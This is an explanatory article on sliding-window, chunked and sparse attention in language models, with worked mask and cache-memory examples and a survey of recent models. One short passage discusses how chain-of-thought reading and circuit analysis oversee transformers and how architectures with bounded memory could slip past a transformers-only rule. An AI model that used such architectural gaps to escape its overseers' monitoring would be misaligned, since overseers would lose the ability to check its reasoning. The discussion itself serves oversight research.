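# Sliding-window and sparse attention: bounded memory and the definition of a transformer

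## What does attention do, and why would anyone limit it?

Attention is the operation that lets a language model use earlier text to predict what comes next. It is the core of the transformer, a neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Most large language models now use some form of the transformer.

In the original design, each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw on every earlier token in the text. This takes a lot of computation and memory when the text is long, so many newer models limit attention. In sliding-window attention, each token draws on only the most recent W tokens, itself included. Sparse attention is the broader term for any attention in which each token draws on only some earlier tokens, chosen either by a fixed pattern or by the model.

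These limits save time and memory, but they can also change what kind of machine the model is. If every layer attends only to a window of tokens, the model carries a fixed amount of information from one token to the next, just as recurrent networks did before transformers replaced them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the base Transformer of 2017). It then revises that vector in a series of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

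Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, using the same weights for every position. Each part adds its result to the position's existing vector.

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), adopted the term and treats the stream as a communication channel. An early layer writes information into it, and a later layer at the same position can read it. Information moves from layer to layer through the residual stream, and from earlier tokens to later ones through attention. Attention is the only route between tokens inside the network, so limiting it limits everything the model can bring forward from earlier text.

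### Queries, keys and values

In an attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what would be useful at a position, the key describes what the position holds, and the value is the content that the position passes on. The model compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

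Write qₙ for the query of token n, kₘ and vₘ for the key and value of token m, and d for the number of entries in a key. The weight that token n gives to token m is:

a(n, m) = M(n, m) · exp(qₙ·kₘ / √d) ÷ Σᵢ M(n, i) · exp(qₙ·kᵢ / √d)

The output for token n is the weighted sum of the values, Σₘ a(n, m) · vₘ.

The exponential followed by the division is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into weights that add up to one. The factor √d keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors.

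M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros. M(n, m) is 1 if token n can attend to token m, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary language model uses a causal mask, with ones wherever m ≤ n, so that no token attends to later tokens. Every form of limited attention amounts to putting more zeros in M.

Sources write the mask differently. Vaswani and colleagues set the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which has the same effect because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) uses ones and zeros but leaves out the current token, so its window of k corresponds to W = k + 1.

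Example:

The model is processing "she" in the text "Mary said that she". The query is (2, 0, 2, 0), so d = 4 and √d = 2. The numbers are invented, and each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score (÷ 2) | exp(score) | Weight, full attention | Weight, W = 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | 0 | 10 |
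| said | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 0 | 4 |
| that | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0 |
| she | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 2 |

With full attention, the output is about 6.52, and most of it comes from "Mary". With a window of two tokens, the output is about 1.46. "Mary" contributes nothing in this layer, however well its key matches the query, and the two tokens in the window receive all the attention weight.

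A real layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 base model had eight heads per layer. A designer can give different heads different masks.

### What full attention costs

Under a causal mask, the first token attends to one position, the second to two, and so on. A text of N tokens therefore needs N(N + 1)/2 comparisons per head, or about half a million for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million, a hundred times as many, for 10,000.

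Full attention took a reasonable amount of computation for the texts used in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) puts the computation for a full attention layer at the order of n²·d, where n is the length of the text and d is the length of each token's vector, against n·d² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore takes less computation when the text is shorter than the vector, as sentences in translation work usually were. For very long sequences, the paper also suggests letting each position attend only to a neighbourhood of r positions, which reduces the computation to the order of r·n·d.

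Texts have since become far longer than the vectors. In *You Only Cache Once*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2024) timed a 7-billion-parameter model on four H100 chips. It took about 110 seconds to read a prompt of 450,000 tokens and 380 seconds to read one of a million, which is about three and a half times as long for a little over twice the text.

Attention also uses memory. A model writes one token at a time, and because of the causal mask, a new token never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens. The model can therefore store these and reuse them at each step instead of reprocessing the whole text. This store, called the key-value cache, grows by one entry in every layer with each token.

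Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give its size as:

2 × B × T × L × H × d × s

B is the number of texts the model handles at once, T the number of tokens in the cache, L the number of layers that store keys and values, H the number of stored heads per layer, d the number of entries per head, and s the number of bytes per entry. The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values.

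Example:

A model with 80 layers, each storing keys and values for eight heads, with 128 entries per key or value and one byte per entry, needs 163,840 bytes of cache per token. For a single text of 512K tokens (524,288), the cache takes up about 86 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues give the same total for a 65-billion-parameter model and point out that it exceeds the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 GPU.

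A large cache also slows the model down. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) traced slow generation to the time the hardware spends reloading keys and values from memory at every step. He proposed that all heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces H. Other designs compress each entry or share entries between layers. All of these make the cache smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

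A sliding window acts on T instead. Once the text is longer than W, the model can throw away its oldest entry each time it adds a new one. If every layer of the 80-layer model above had a window of 4,096 tokens, the cache would stop growing at about 0.67 gigabytes. (This saving depends on throwing entries away. A model that chooses afresh at each step which few tokens to read must generally keep all the candidates.)

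Windowed layers cannot use text they have discarded. Designers therefore often keep full attention in some layers so that information can still travel across the whole text, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains.

People usually limit attention to save computation and memory, but doing so may also improve quality. Tan and colleagues note that having more candidates can make it harder for a model to retrieve the right one. Li and Cotterell found that small models that mixed full and local attention predicted text better than models with full attention alone.

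### Recurrence, state and finite automata

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a vector called the hidden state. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the current token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A recurrent network's state stays the same size however many tokens it has read. Whatever the network retains from earlier text has to fit into that state, and each new token takes the same amount of work. The weakness is in training, where step t cannot begin until step t − 1 has finished, so the hardware cannot work on all positions of a text at once. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence largely for this reason.

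A finite automaton is the simplest form of the same idea. It has a finite list of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. It accepts a string if it finishes in one of the states designated as accepting.

Example:

An automaton checks that a closing bracket immediately follows each opening bracket, as in "()()". It starts in state A, which is accepting. An opening bracket takes it from A to state B, and a closing bracket takes it back to A. Any other bracket leads to a dead end. The automaton is in state A after both "()" and "()()", so its later behavior can't depend on which of the two it has read.

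A recurrent network on a real computer is a finite automaton too, though a very large one. A state stored in b bits can have at most 2ᵇ different values, and the designer fixes b before the network reads any text. More generally, a system is called finite-state if its future behaviour depends only on its input and on which of finitely many internal states it is in.

A transformer also carries stored keys and values from step to step. Shazeer described them as tensors that "encode the state of the attention layers". With full attention, this state grows as the text gets longer.

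### Linear attention and state-space models

Windows are one way to stop the growth. Two other families of layer stop it by summarising all earlier tokens in a fixed-size state.

*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced linear attention. It replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a product, φ(qₙ)·φ(kₘ), where φ is a simple function that makes every entry positive. The model can then take the query outside the sum over earlier tokens, leaving a matrix S and a vector z that it updates at each step: Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + φ(kₙ)vₙᵀ and zₙ = zₙ₋₁ + φ(kₙ). The output is φ(qₙ)ᵀSₙ divided by φ(qₙ)ᵀzₙ. The model can therefore discard old keys and values, but it can't look any of them up individually afterward. The paper reports generation up to 4,000 times faster than with ordinary attention on very long sequences.

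They also argued that any transformer layer with a causal mask is a recurrent network in this sense, "in theory even the ones using softmax attention". But, as they acknowledge, the φ that reproduces softmax exactly has infinitely many entries, so the resulting state has no finite size. Asking whether a model can be written as a recurrence is therefore of little use without also asking how large the state is and whether it grows.

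State-space models are based on the mathematics of control systems. The layer updates a hidden state by hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ and produces the output yₜ = C·hₜ. In early versions, A, B and C were the same for every token, so the layer could not selectively keep important tokens and ignore filler. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made B, C and the size of the update step depend on the current token, and reported that a 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size. They attribute both the effectiveness and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress the text at all, whereas a recurrent model is only as good as its compression. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) showed that state-space models and some variants of attention are closely related mathematically. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports tests of a newer state-space layer both alone and in models that interleave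 it with other kinds of layer.

A windowed layer keeps a few recent tokens exactly and drops the rest, while these layers keep an approximate record of all the tokens.

### Chain of thought and oversight

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can extend the computation by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it writes is fed back into the bottom layer as new input. This text, written before the answer, is called the chain of thought, and it serves as working memory. Because it is in ordinary language, a person or a monitoring program can read it, unlike the numbers in a cache or a hidden state. It may not contain all of the reasoning, since the layers also do work that isn't written out.

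Overseers can read a model's chain of thought or study the network's internal components. Elhage and colleagues studied the components of attention-only transformers with one and two layers, and identified heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Their method follows information from head to head through the residual stream, so it relies on the model having attention heads and a residual stream.

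Researchers developed much of today's AI oversight on transformers, and it might not carry over to other architectures. Some people would therefore confine AI development to transformers, even when AI systems are designing their own successors. Limited attention makes such a rule hard to apply, because a model with a window in every layer has the queries, keys, values, heads and residual stream of a transformer but can have the fixed memory of a recurrent network.

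Mixed designs are already common. Tan and colleagues examined 27 hand-selected model releases from 2026 and classed 17 as hybrids, most of which alternate local and global attention layers, or recurrent and attention layers. It is unclear which of these models a rule that permits only transformers would allow.

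## Which earlier tokens can each token read under the different patterns?

Every form of limited attention fills in the mask M by a rule, and one row is enough to show how the rule works. The examples below show the row for token 14 in a text of 16 tokens, numbered from 1. Each row lists M(14, 1) to M(14, 16) in groups of four. Under full causal attention, the row is `1111 1111 1111 1100`.

### Windows and chunks

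The mask for a sliding window of size W is:

M(n, m) = 1 if 0 ≤ n − m ≤ W − 1, and 0 otherwise.

A dilated window also reads W tokens, but spaces them g positions apart. It covers a longer stretch of text for the same amount of work:

M(n, m) = 1 if n − m is one of 0, g, 2g, …, (W − 1)g, and 0 otherwise.

Chunked attention divides the text into chunks of C tokens. Each token reads itself and the earlier tokens of its own chunk:

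M(n, m) = 1 if m ≤ n and tokens m and n are in the same chunk, and 0 otherwise.

Example:

| Pattern | Row for token 14 | Tokens it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, W = 4 | `0000 0000 0011 1100` | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Dilated window, W = 4, g = 2 | `0000 0001 0101 0100` | 8, 10, 12, 14 |
| Chunks, C = 4 | `0000 0000 0000 1100` | 13, 14 |

Token 14 is the second token of its chunk, so it reads only two tokens. Token 16 reads four, and token 17 reads only itself.

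The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) traces windows to early models such as Image Transformer and Sparse Transformer. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) used windows to process long documents. Each token reads w/2 tokens to its left and w/2 to its right. The left half corresponds to W = w/2 + 1 in the notation used here.

Beltagy and colleagues also tested different window sizes in a small model that predicts text one character at a time. Windows that grew from 32 at the bottom layer to 512 at the top gave an error of 1.21 bits per character. A fixed window of 230 gave 1.23, and shrinking windows gave 1.24. Dilating two heads reduced the error only from 1.21 to 1.20. The researchers left the lower layers undilated so that those layers could use the immediate context. Dilating every head in every layer with g = 2 would also prevent information from passing between even-numbered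 and odd-numbered tokens.

Meta's Llama 4 models use chunks. *ChunkedCausalMask*, a documentation page from the software company Modular, shows the mask for a chunk size of four, in which the fourth token reads four positions and the fifth reads only itself. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.llama.llama4_utils* documents code with a default chunk size of 8,192 tokens. This code folds the chunks into the batch dimension, which normally separates unrelated texts, so the layer processes each chunk as a separate text.

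With either windows or chunks, the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. For 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, a head makes about 400 million comparisons, against 5 billion with full attention. Chunks of 4,096 would need about half as many comparisons as the window, since a token in a chunk of length C reads (C + 1)/2 positions on average.

The memory also stops growing. NVIDIA's *Long Sequences*, an undated guide to its TensorRT LLM software for running language models, describes the cache of a windowed layer as a circular buffer. With W = 4, the entry for token 14 overwrites the entry for token 10. A layer with a dilated window has to store more entries than it reads at once. Token 14 skips tokens 9, 11 and 13, but token 15 reads all three, so the layer keeps a fixed number of entries, (W − 1)g + 1, which is seven in the example.

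(Software does not always deliver the whole saving. TensorRT LLM lets each layer have its own window, but NVIDIA's guide warns that the memory it sets aside still depends on the largest one.)

### How far information can travel

A windowed layer carries information forward by at most W − 1 tokens. A stack of such layers carries it further, because each layer reads vectors that the layer below has already mixed. The limit follows step by step:

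1. After the first layer, the vector at token n depends on tokens n − (W − 1) to n.
2. The second layer reads the first-layer vectors in the same range. The oldest of these is at token n − (W − 1), and it already depends on tokens as far back as n − 2(W − 1).
3. Every further layer adds another W − 1. After L layers, the vector at token n can depend on tokens as far back as n − L(W − 1), and on nothing earlier.

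The reach is therefore L(W − 1) earlier tokens. If the layers have different windows, the reach is the sum of their values of W − 1. Dilation multiplies the reach by g.

Example:

With W = 4 and three layers, the reach is nine tokens. Information from token 5 can get to token 14 through tokens 8 and 11. If each of the 80 layers in the model from the previous section had a window of 4,096 tokens, the reach would be 80 × 4,095 = 327,600 tokens.

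Beltagy and colleagues give the span as the number of layers times w. This agrees with the formula because half of their span lies to the right of the token.

The reach is an upper limit. Information from the oldest token within reach can travel by only one route and has to survive every step. By the time the model processes token 14 in the example, it has discarded its stored entries for token 5 in all three layers. Whatever remains of token 5 is in the vectors of later tokens that read it, directly or through others. A cache of four tokens per layer can therefore hold traces of older text.

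Stacking layers does not extend the reach of chunked attention if every layer has its chunk boundaries in the same places. Token 13 is the first token of its chunk, so it reads only itself in every layer and never receives information from token 12. A sliding window of the same size would let it read tokens 10 to 12 directly and, through them, older text. In a chunk of C tokens, the last token can reach back at most C − 1 tokens, and the first cannot reach back at all.

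Information crosses a chunk boundary only through the text itself. If the model wrote token 13, it chose that token based on the previous chunk, so the token carries a little information across the boundary. To let more through, a designer has to move the boundaries in some layers or let some layers attend to the whole text.

### Strides, global tokens and random links

Several designs from 2019 and 2020 tried to reduce computation while still letting tokens read distant text. They are now mostly of historical interest, although parts of them are in use again.

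Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, began by looking at a 128-layer network that they had trained on small images with full attention. Most of its layers gave real weight to only a few positions. Two layers had divided the work so that one handled the pixel's row and the other its column. Child and colleagues built the same division into the mask, using two heads and a stride S:

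- the first head reads the current token and the S tokens before it;
- the second head reads every S-th token, counting back from the current one.

In strided attention, information from any earlier token can reach any later one in two steps. With a stride of S = 4, token 14 does not read token 3 in either head, but token 6 reads token 3 through the first head, and token 14 then reads token 6 through the second.

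With a stride of S in a sequence of n tokens, each token reads roughly S + n/S positions. This number is smallest when S is close to √n, which makes the total work on the order of n√n. With 65,536 tokens and a stride of 256, each token reads about 512 positions.

Strides suit images because, when the stride is as long as a row of pixels, the second head reads the earlier pixels in the same column. Child and colleagues found that the network could fail to route information properly on text, which has no such regular period, so the token exactly 256 positions back is not especially likely to be relevant.

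For text they used a fixed pattern instead. The first head reads the current block of S tokens up to the current token, and the second reads the last c tokens of every earlier block. Those c tokens have to summarise their block for all later blocks. One per block was too few, so they used 8, 16 or 32 with blocks of 128 or 256 tokens.

Longformer added global tokens to its window. A global token can read the whole text, and every other token can read it. Beltagy and colleagues made one special token global for classification and all the question's tokens global for question answering, so designers have to know the task in advance. In a model that generates text from left to right, a global token can't read the tokens after it, though they can read it. If token 1 is global, it therefore collects no information from the rest of the text.

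In *Big Bird*, Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) treated the mask as a graph in which each 1 links two tokens. In a random graph, even a sparse one, the shortest path between two points grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. They therefore let each token read a few others chosen at random in advance, in addition to the window and the global tokens.

Example:

With S = 4, a window of four, token 1 as the global token and two random links (to tokens 6 and 9), the rows are:

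| Pattern | Row for token 14 | Tokens it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Strided, first head | `0000 0000 0111 1100` | 10 to 14 |
| Strided, second head | `0100 0100 0100 0100` | 2, 6, 10, 14 |
| Fixed, both heads, c = 1 | `0001 0001 0001 1100` | 4, 8, 12, 13, 14 |
| Window and global token | `1000 0000 0011 1100` | 1, 11 to 14 |
| Window, global token and random links | `1000 0100 1011 1100` | 1, 6, 9, 11 to 14 |

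The rows for Longformer and BigBird show only the left half of the mask, because both models also read to the right.

In tests by Zaheer and colleagues on texts of 512 tokens, full attention scored 88.5 on SQuAD, a question-answering test. The window alone scored 76.4, random links alone 83.0, and the two together 85.1. The remaining gap is one reason for adding global tokens. Another is their proof that a network whose mask contains a single token linked to all the others in both directions can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on bounded inputs, though it may need more layers. They also describe a task on which any sufficiently sparse mask requires far more layers than full attention does.

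### Letting the model choose

Each of these masks is the same for every text. Child and colleagues had already seen a problem with this, because some layers of their network with full attention read different positions depending on the image. Newer designs compute a new mask for each token. The model gives every earlier token, or block of tokens, a score that takes little computation, and then reads only those with the highest scores.

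**Mixture of Block Attention.** *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Moonshot AI uses for its Kimi models. The method divides the text into blocks of B tokens and averages the keys in each block. A block's score for a token is the dot product of the token's query with that average. The token reads the k blocks with the highest scores. It always reads its own block, up to its own position, and never reads a later block. The token's own block needs a separate rule because its average would include the keys of later tokens.

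With blocks of four, token 14 might read its own block and block 2, which gives the row `0000 1111 0000 1100`. Another token, or the same token in another text, might read block 1 instead. Lu and colleagues point out that a window is the special case in which the most recent blocks are always selected.

An average can hide a good match, however.

Example:

If a query has dot products of 8, 0, 0 and 0 with the four keys in one block and 3, 3, 3 and 3 with those in another, the averages are 2 and 3. The model therefore selects the second block and misses the key with the highest dot product. With blocks of two, the pair (8, 0) has the highest average, 4, so the model selects the block containing that key.

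Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* and reached the same conclusion, that the method depends on how well its scores separate relevant blocks from irrelevant ones and that smaller blocks help. Smaller blocks run slowly with ordinary GPU code, so they wrote their own GPU code. They report that the improved method matched full attention.

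**Native Sparse Attention.** Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, combine three branches, each with its own keys and values:

- compression: a small network turns each stretch of 32 tokens into one entry, starting a new stretch every 16 tokens, and the token reads all of these entries;
- selection: the attention weights from the first branch show which parts of the text matter, and the token reads the best 16 blocks of 64 tokens in full;
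- window: the token reads the most recent 512 tokens.

The model then multiplies each of the three outputs by a learned weight between 0 and 1 and adds them up. The window has its own branch because local patterns are quick to learn and would otherwise dominate training, leaving the other two branches poorly trained. Selecting whole blocks suits the hardware, which reads neighbouring entries faster than scattered ones.

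The second and third branches together read at most 1,024 + 512 = 1,536 tokens. The first reads about one entry for every 16 tokens of text, so the total still grows with the length of the text: 2,048 entries for 8,192 tokens, 5,632 for 65,536, and about 64,000 for a million.

**DeepSeek Sparse Attention.** *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later method that selects single tokens. A small component, the lightning indexer, scores every earlier token:

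I(n, m) = Σⱼ wₙⱼ · ReLU(qₙⱼ · kₘ)

Here j runs over the heads of the indexer, which has its own small queries and keys. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights w come from the current token. The main attention then reads the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

DeepSeek added this to a model it had already trained with full attention. It first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to imitate how full attention was weighted across tokens. It then switched the selection on and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps. In DeepSeek's own tests, the resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor on both short and long texts.

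In a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention reads one token in 64, but *ADIndex* (2026) points out that the indexer must still score the entire earlier text for each new token. Each score takes little compute, but the work per token keeps growing with the length of the text. According to *IndexCache* (2026), indexing takes a significant share of all attention work in long texts.

### Bounded reads and bounded storage

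A layer can read only a few entries at each step and still have to store all of them. The model can discard the entry for token m only when the mask M(n, m) is 0 for every future token n.

Under a sliding window, the model can discard a token W steps after it arrives. Under chunked attention, it can empty the whole store at the end of each chunk. Under strided attention, it can never discard a token, because later tokens may still read it. For example, token 14 skips token 3, but tokens 15 and 19 read it. Under the fixed pattern, the model can discard most of a finished block but must permanently keep the block's c summary tokens, so the store keeps growing, though more slowly than under strided attention.

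With learned selection, future rows of the mask depend on queries that have not been computed yet. Any cache entry could rank among the top 2,048 for a later query, so the model keeps every entry, along with the keys that the indexer needs. *KARA* (2026) notes that methods of this kind typically do not shrink the cache.

If there are only a few global tokens, all at the start of the text, the model keeps them along with the window, and the store stays a fixed size. Many windowed models keep a few initial tokens this way as attention sinks. A global token that may come later has to read everything before it, so the model can't discard anything in the meantime.

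For every mask, the table gives the figures for one head in one layer of a model that writes from left to right. Longformer's main version and BigBird's encoder do not work this way. G is the number of global tokens, and R is the number of random links.

| Pattern | Entries token n reads | Work for N tokens | Entries in store after N tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | n | N²/2 | N |
| Sliding window | W | N·W | W |
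| Dilated window | W | N·W | (W − 1)g + 1 |
| Chunks | 1 to C | N·C/2 | at most C |
| Strided | about S + n/S | order N√N | N |
| Fixed | up to S + c·n/S | order c·N√N | about S + c·N/S |
| Window and global tokens | W + G | N(W + G) | W + G if all are at the start, otherwise up to N |
| Window, global tokens and random links | W + G + R | N(W + G + R) | up to N |
| Mixture of Block Attention | about k·B, plus n/B averages | N·k·B + N²/2B | N |
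| Native Sparse Attention | about 1,536 + n/16 | 1,536N + N²/32 | N, plus N/16 compressed |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 2,048, plus n index scores | 2,048N, plus N²/2 index scores | N, plus N index keys |

Only the windows and the chunks limit both columns in every case.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that combine two kinds of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention merges every few tokens into one entry, and each token reads only the entries that an indexer ranks highest. Heavily compressed attention merges far more tokens into each entry, and each token reads all the entries. Both kinds of layer also have a sliding window, because a token can read an entry only once its block of tokens is complete and would otherwise miss the tokens just before it.

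In the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) reports that, for 32 texts of 64K tokens each, a window takes 4.2 megabytes per layer, a heavily compressed cache takes 16.8 and a selecting layer takes 671.1. Doubling the length of the texts would double the last two figures and leave the window at 4.2 megabytes.

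Engineers can move such a store to cheaper memory because each step reads little of it. *LeanSparse* (2026) keeps the attention entries in the host computer's memory and only the indexer's keys on the GPU. The model can still read any entry.

### Which patterns are still in use

The sliding window has lasted best, both as a layer of its own and as one branch of a larger design. Learned selection, often combined with compression, has replaced strides and random links as the way to reach distant text with little compute. DeepSeek's 2026 designs use neither strides nor random links. Heavily compressed attention somewhat resembles the fixed pattern, since both use one entry to represent a long block. But heavily compressed attention computes that entry from the whole block, whereas the Sparse Transformer relied on a particular token to collect the information.

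*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 layers. The first two use only a sliding window, and the other 38 use a newer form of compressed sparse attention. The store has a fixed size in the two windowed layers but not in the model as a whole, because even one layer with a growing store makes the total grow.

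## Which models use limited attention today, and how much memory does it save?

A model's store stops growing only if every layer discards old entries. The first version of Mistral 7B met that condition. Most later models with windowed layers don't, because they keep some layers that can attend to the whole text.

### Models with a window in every layer

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) described a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI. Each of its 32 layers had a window of 4,096 tokens and a cache that was a circular buffer with 4,096 slots.

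The paper defines the window in one place as "at most W tokens" and in another as positions i − W to i, which is W + 1 tokens. The cache has 4,096 slots, which fits the first definition with W = 4,096. The reach is then 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens, consistent with the theoretical attention span of 131K that Jiang and colleagues give.

Example:

Each layer of Mistral 7B stores keys and values for eight heads, with 128 entries per key or value. At two bytes per entry, the 32 layers need 131,072 bytes per token. With full attention, a text of 32,768 tokens would take up about 4.3 gigabytes. With the window, the cache stops growing at about 0.54 gigabytes, which is the eightfold saving that Jiang and colleagues report. (The next section counts the bits in such a state.)

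Jiang and colleagues write that the saving did not affect quality. But they compared Mistral 7B with Meta's Llama models, not with a full-attention version of the same model, so their results don't isolate the effect of the window.

Mistral AI soon dropped the sliding window in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has a context of 32K tokens, according to *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024). With this model, the text in the example would therefore take up the full 4.3 gigabytes again.

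Few other models have a window in every layer. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026) collects fact sheets on language models, most with openly available weights. In its entries for 2026 releases up to 23 November, every model with windowed layers also has layers that read, select from or compress the whole earlier text. The gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* page counts mechanisms across 138 model cards, including one for xLSTM 7B, a recurrent model with no attention layers. It classes 46 cards as mixing local and global layers and has no category for models windowed throughout. The gallery is a selection, and several cards can belong to one model family, so these figures give only a rough idea of how common each design is.

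One likely reason is quality. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) describes work to make an existing OpenAI model faster. The researchers warn that converting all of a model's full-attention layers to windowed ones usually causes a serious loss of quality, because some layers depend on distant text. They therefore scored the full-attention layers and gave a window of 8,192 tokens only to those that could best do without distant text. Their warning applies to models that have already learned to use full attention, and a model trained with windows from the start might cope better.

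Some mixed models contain a small component that uses only windowed attention. In Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, this component is a block of 0.33 billion parameters that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. The block also receives the main model's hidden state, so it doesn't rely only on its own window.

### Models that mix local and global layers

Google's Gemma 2 (2024) alternated global layers with local layers that had a window of 4,096 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five local layers for every global one and a local window of 1,024 tokens. The stated aim was to reduce the memory the cache needs for long texts.

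OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models whose layers alternate between a 128-token window and full attention. *Graphical einops* (2026) reports the same pattern in the larger model's file, where 18 of the 36 layers use a window.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines the small window of gpt-oss with Gemma 3's ratio of windowed to global layers. The model has eight groups of five windowed layers followed by a global one, except that the first layer is also global, which leaves 39 windowed and 9 global layers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the same layout in a later generation and explains that the first global layer stabilises early learning.

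All three Trinity models from the American company Arcee AI use three local layers for each global one (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). The local layers use rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens, and the global layers use no position information of their own. Several other 2026 models do the same, including those from Meta and Marin in the table below.

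The gallery also lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and both sizes of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) as mixed. Llama 4's local layers use the chunks described in the previous section.

The dates and layer counts for the table's 2026 entries come from the gallery, except those for MiMo-V2-Flash. The Gemma 4 window sizes come from *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*.

| Model | Report or release | Window (W) | Local to global | Layers (local + global) |
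|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first version | October 2023 | 4,096 | all local | 32 + 0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 4,096 | 1:1 | – |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1,024 | 5:1 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 128 | 1:1 | 12 + 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 128 | 1:1 | 18 + 18 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | 128 | 5:1, plus first layer | 39 + 9 |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | – | 3:1 | 45 + 15 |
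| Gemma 4 E4B | April 2026 | 512 | 5:1 | 35 + 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 1,024 | 5:1 | 50 + 10 |
| Mellum2 Thinking (JetBrains) | June 2026 | 1,024 | 3:1 | 21 + 7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 1,024 | 5:1 | 40 + 8 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 2,048 | 3:1 | 39 + 13 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 128 | 6:1 | 60 + 10 |
| Reflection Beam | October 2026 | 512 | about 5:1 | 43 + 9 |
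| Recursive Flint | October 2026 | 513 | 2.5:1 | 35 + 14 |
| Marin Mochi | November 2026 | 2,048 | 3:1 | 36 + 12 |

The figure for Recursive Flint looks odd because the count used here includes the current token. Its local layers attend to that token and the 512 before it.

The share of layers that are global has fallen from half in Gemma 2 and gpt-oss to a quarter or less in most of the 2026 models in the table. Developers agree less on window length. Marin's window is 16 times as long as Xiaomi's, although both were building large models with long contexts. Even MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, mixes global and limited-attention layers.

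Some developers have replaced the remaining global layers with learned selection. Naive-N0.5-Flash, released in September 2026, is based on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. It keeps MiMo-V2.5's 39 windowed layers and uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in the other nine, so no layer uses full attention. StepFun's Step-5 Preview, released the same month, has 69 windowed layers and 23 sparse ones.

This reduces how much of the cache the model reads, but not how much it stores. The gallery lists a cache of 217.5 kibibytes per token (1 kibibyte is 1,024 bytes) for MiMo-V2.5 and 219.75 for Naive-N0.5-Flash. Naive-N0.5-Flash, the sparse version, needs slightly more because it also stores the indexer's keys.

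### How much of the cache is left

In an interleaved model, a windowed layer stores W entries and a global layer stores one for every token. If there are r local layers for each global one, and every layer stores entries of the same size, a text of N tokens (N at least W) needs this share of the cache that full attention would need:

(r·W + N) ÷ ((r + 1)·N)

Example:

Five layers have a window of 1,024 and one layer is global. The text has 131,072 tokens.

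- The five local layers store 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 entries.
- The global layer stores 131,072 entries.
- Together they store 136,192 entries.
- Six global layers would store 6 × 131,072 = 786,432 entries.

The cache is therefore 17.3% of its size under full attention, and the single global layer accounts for 96.2% of what remains.

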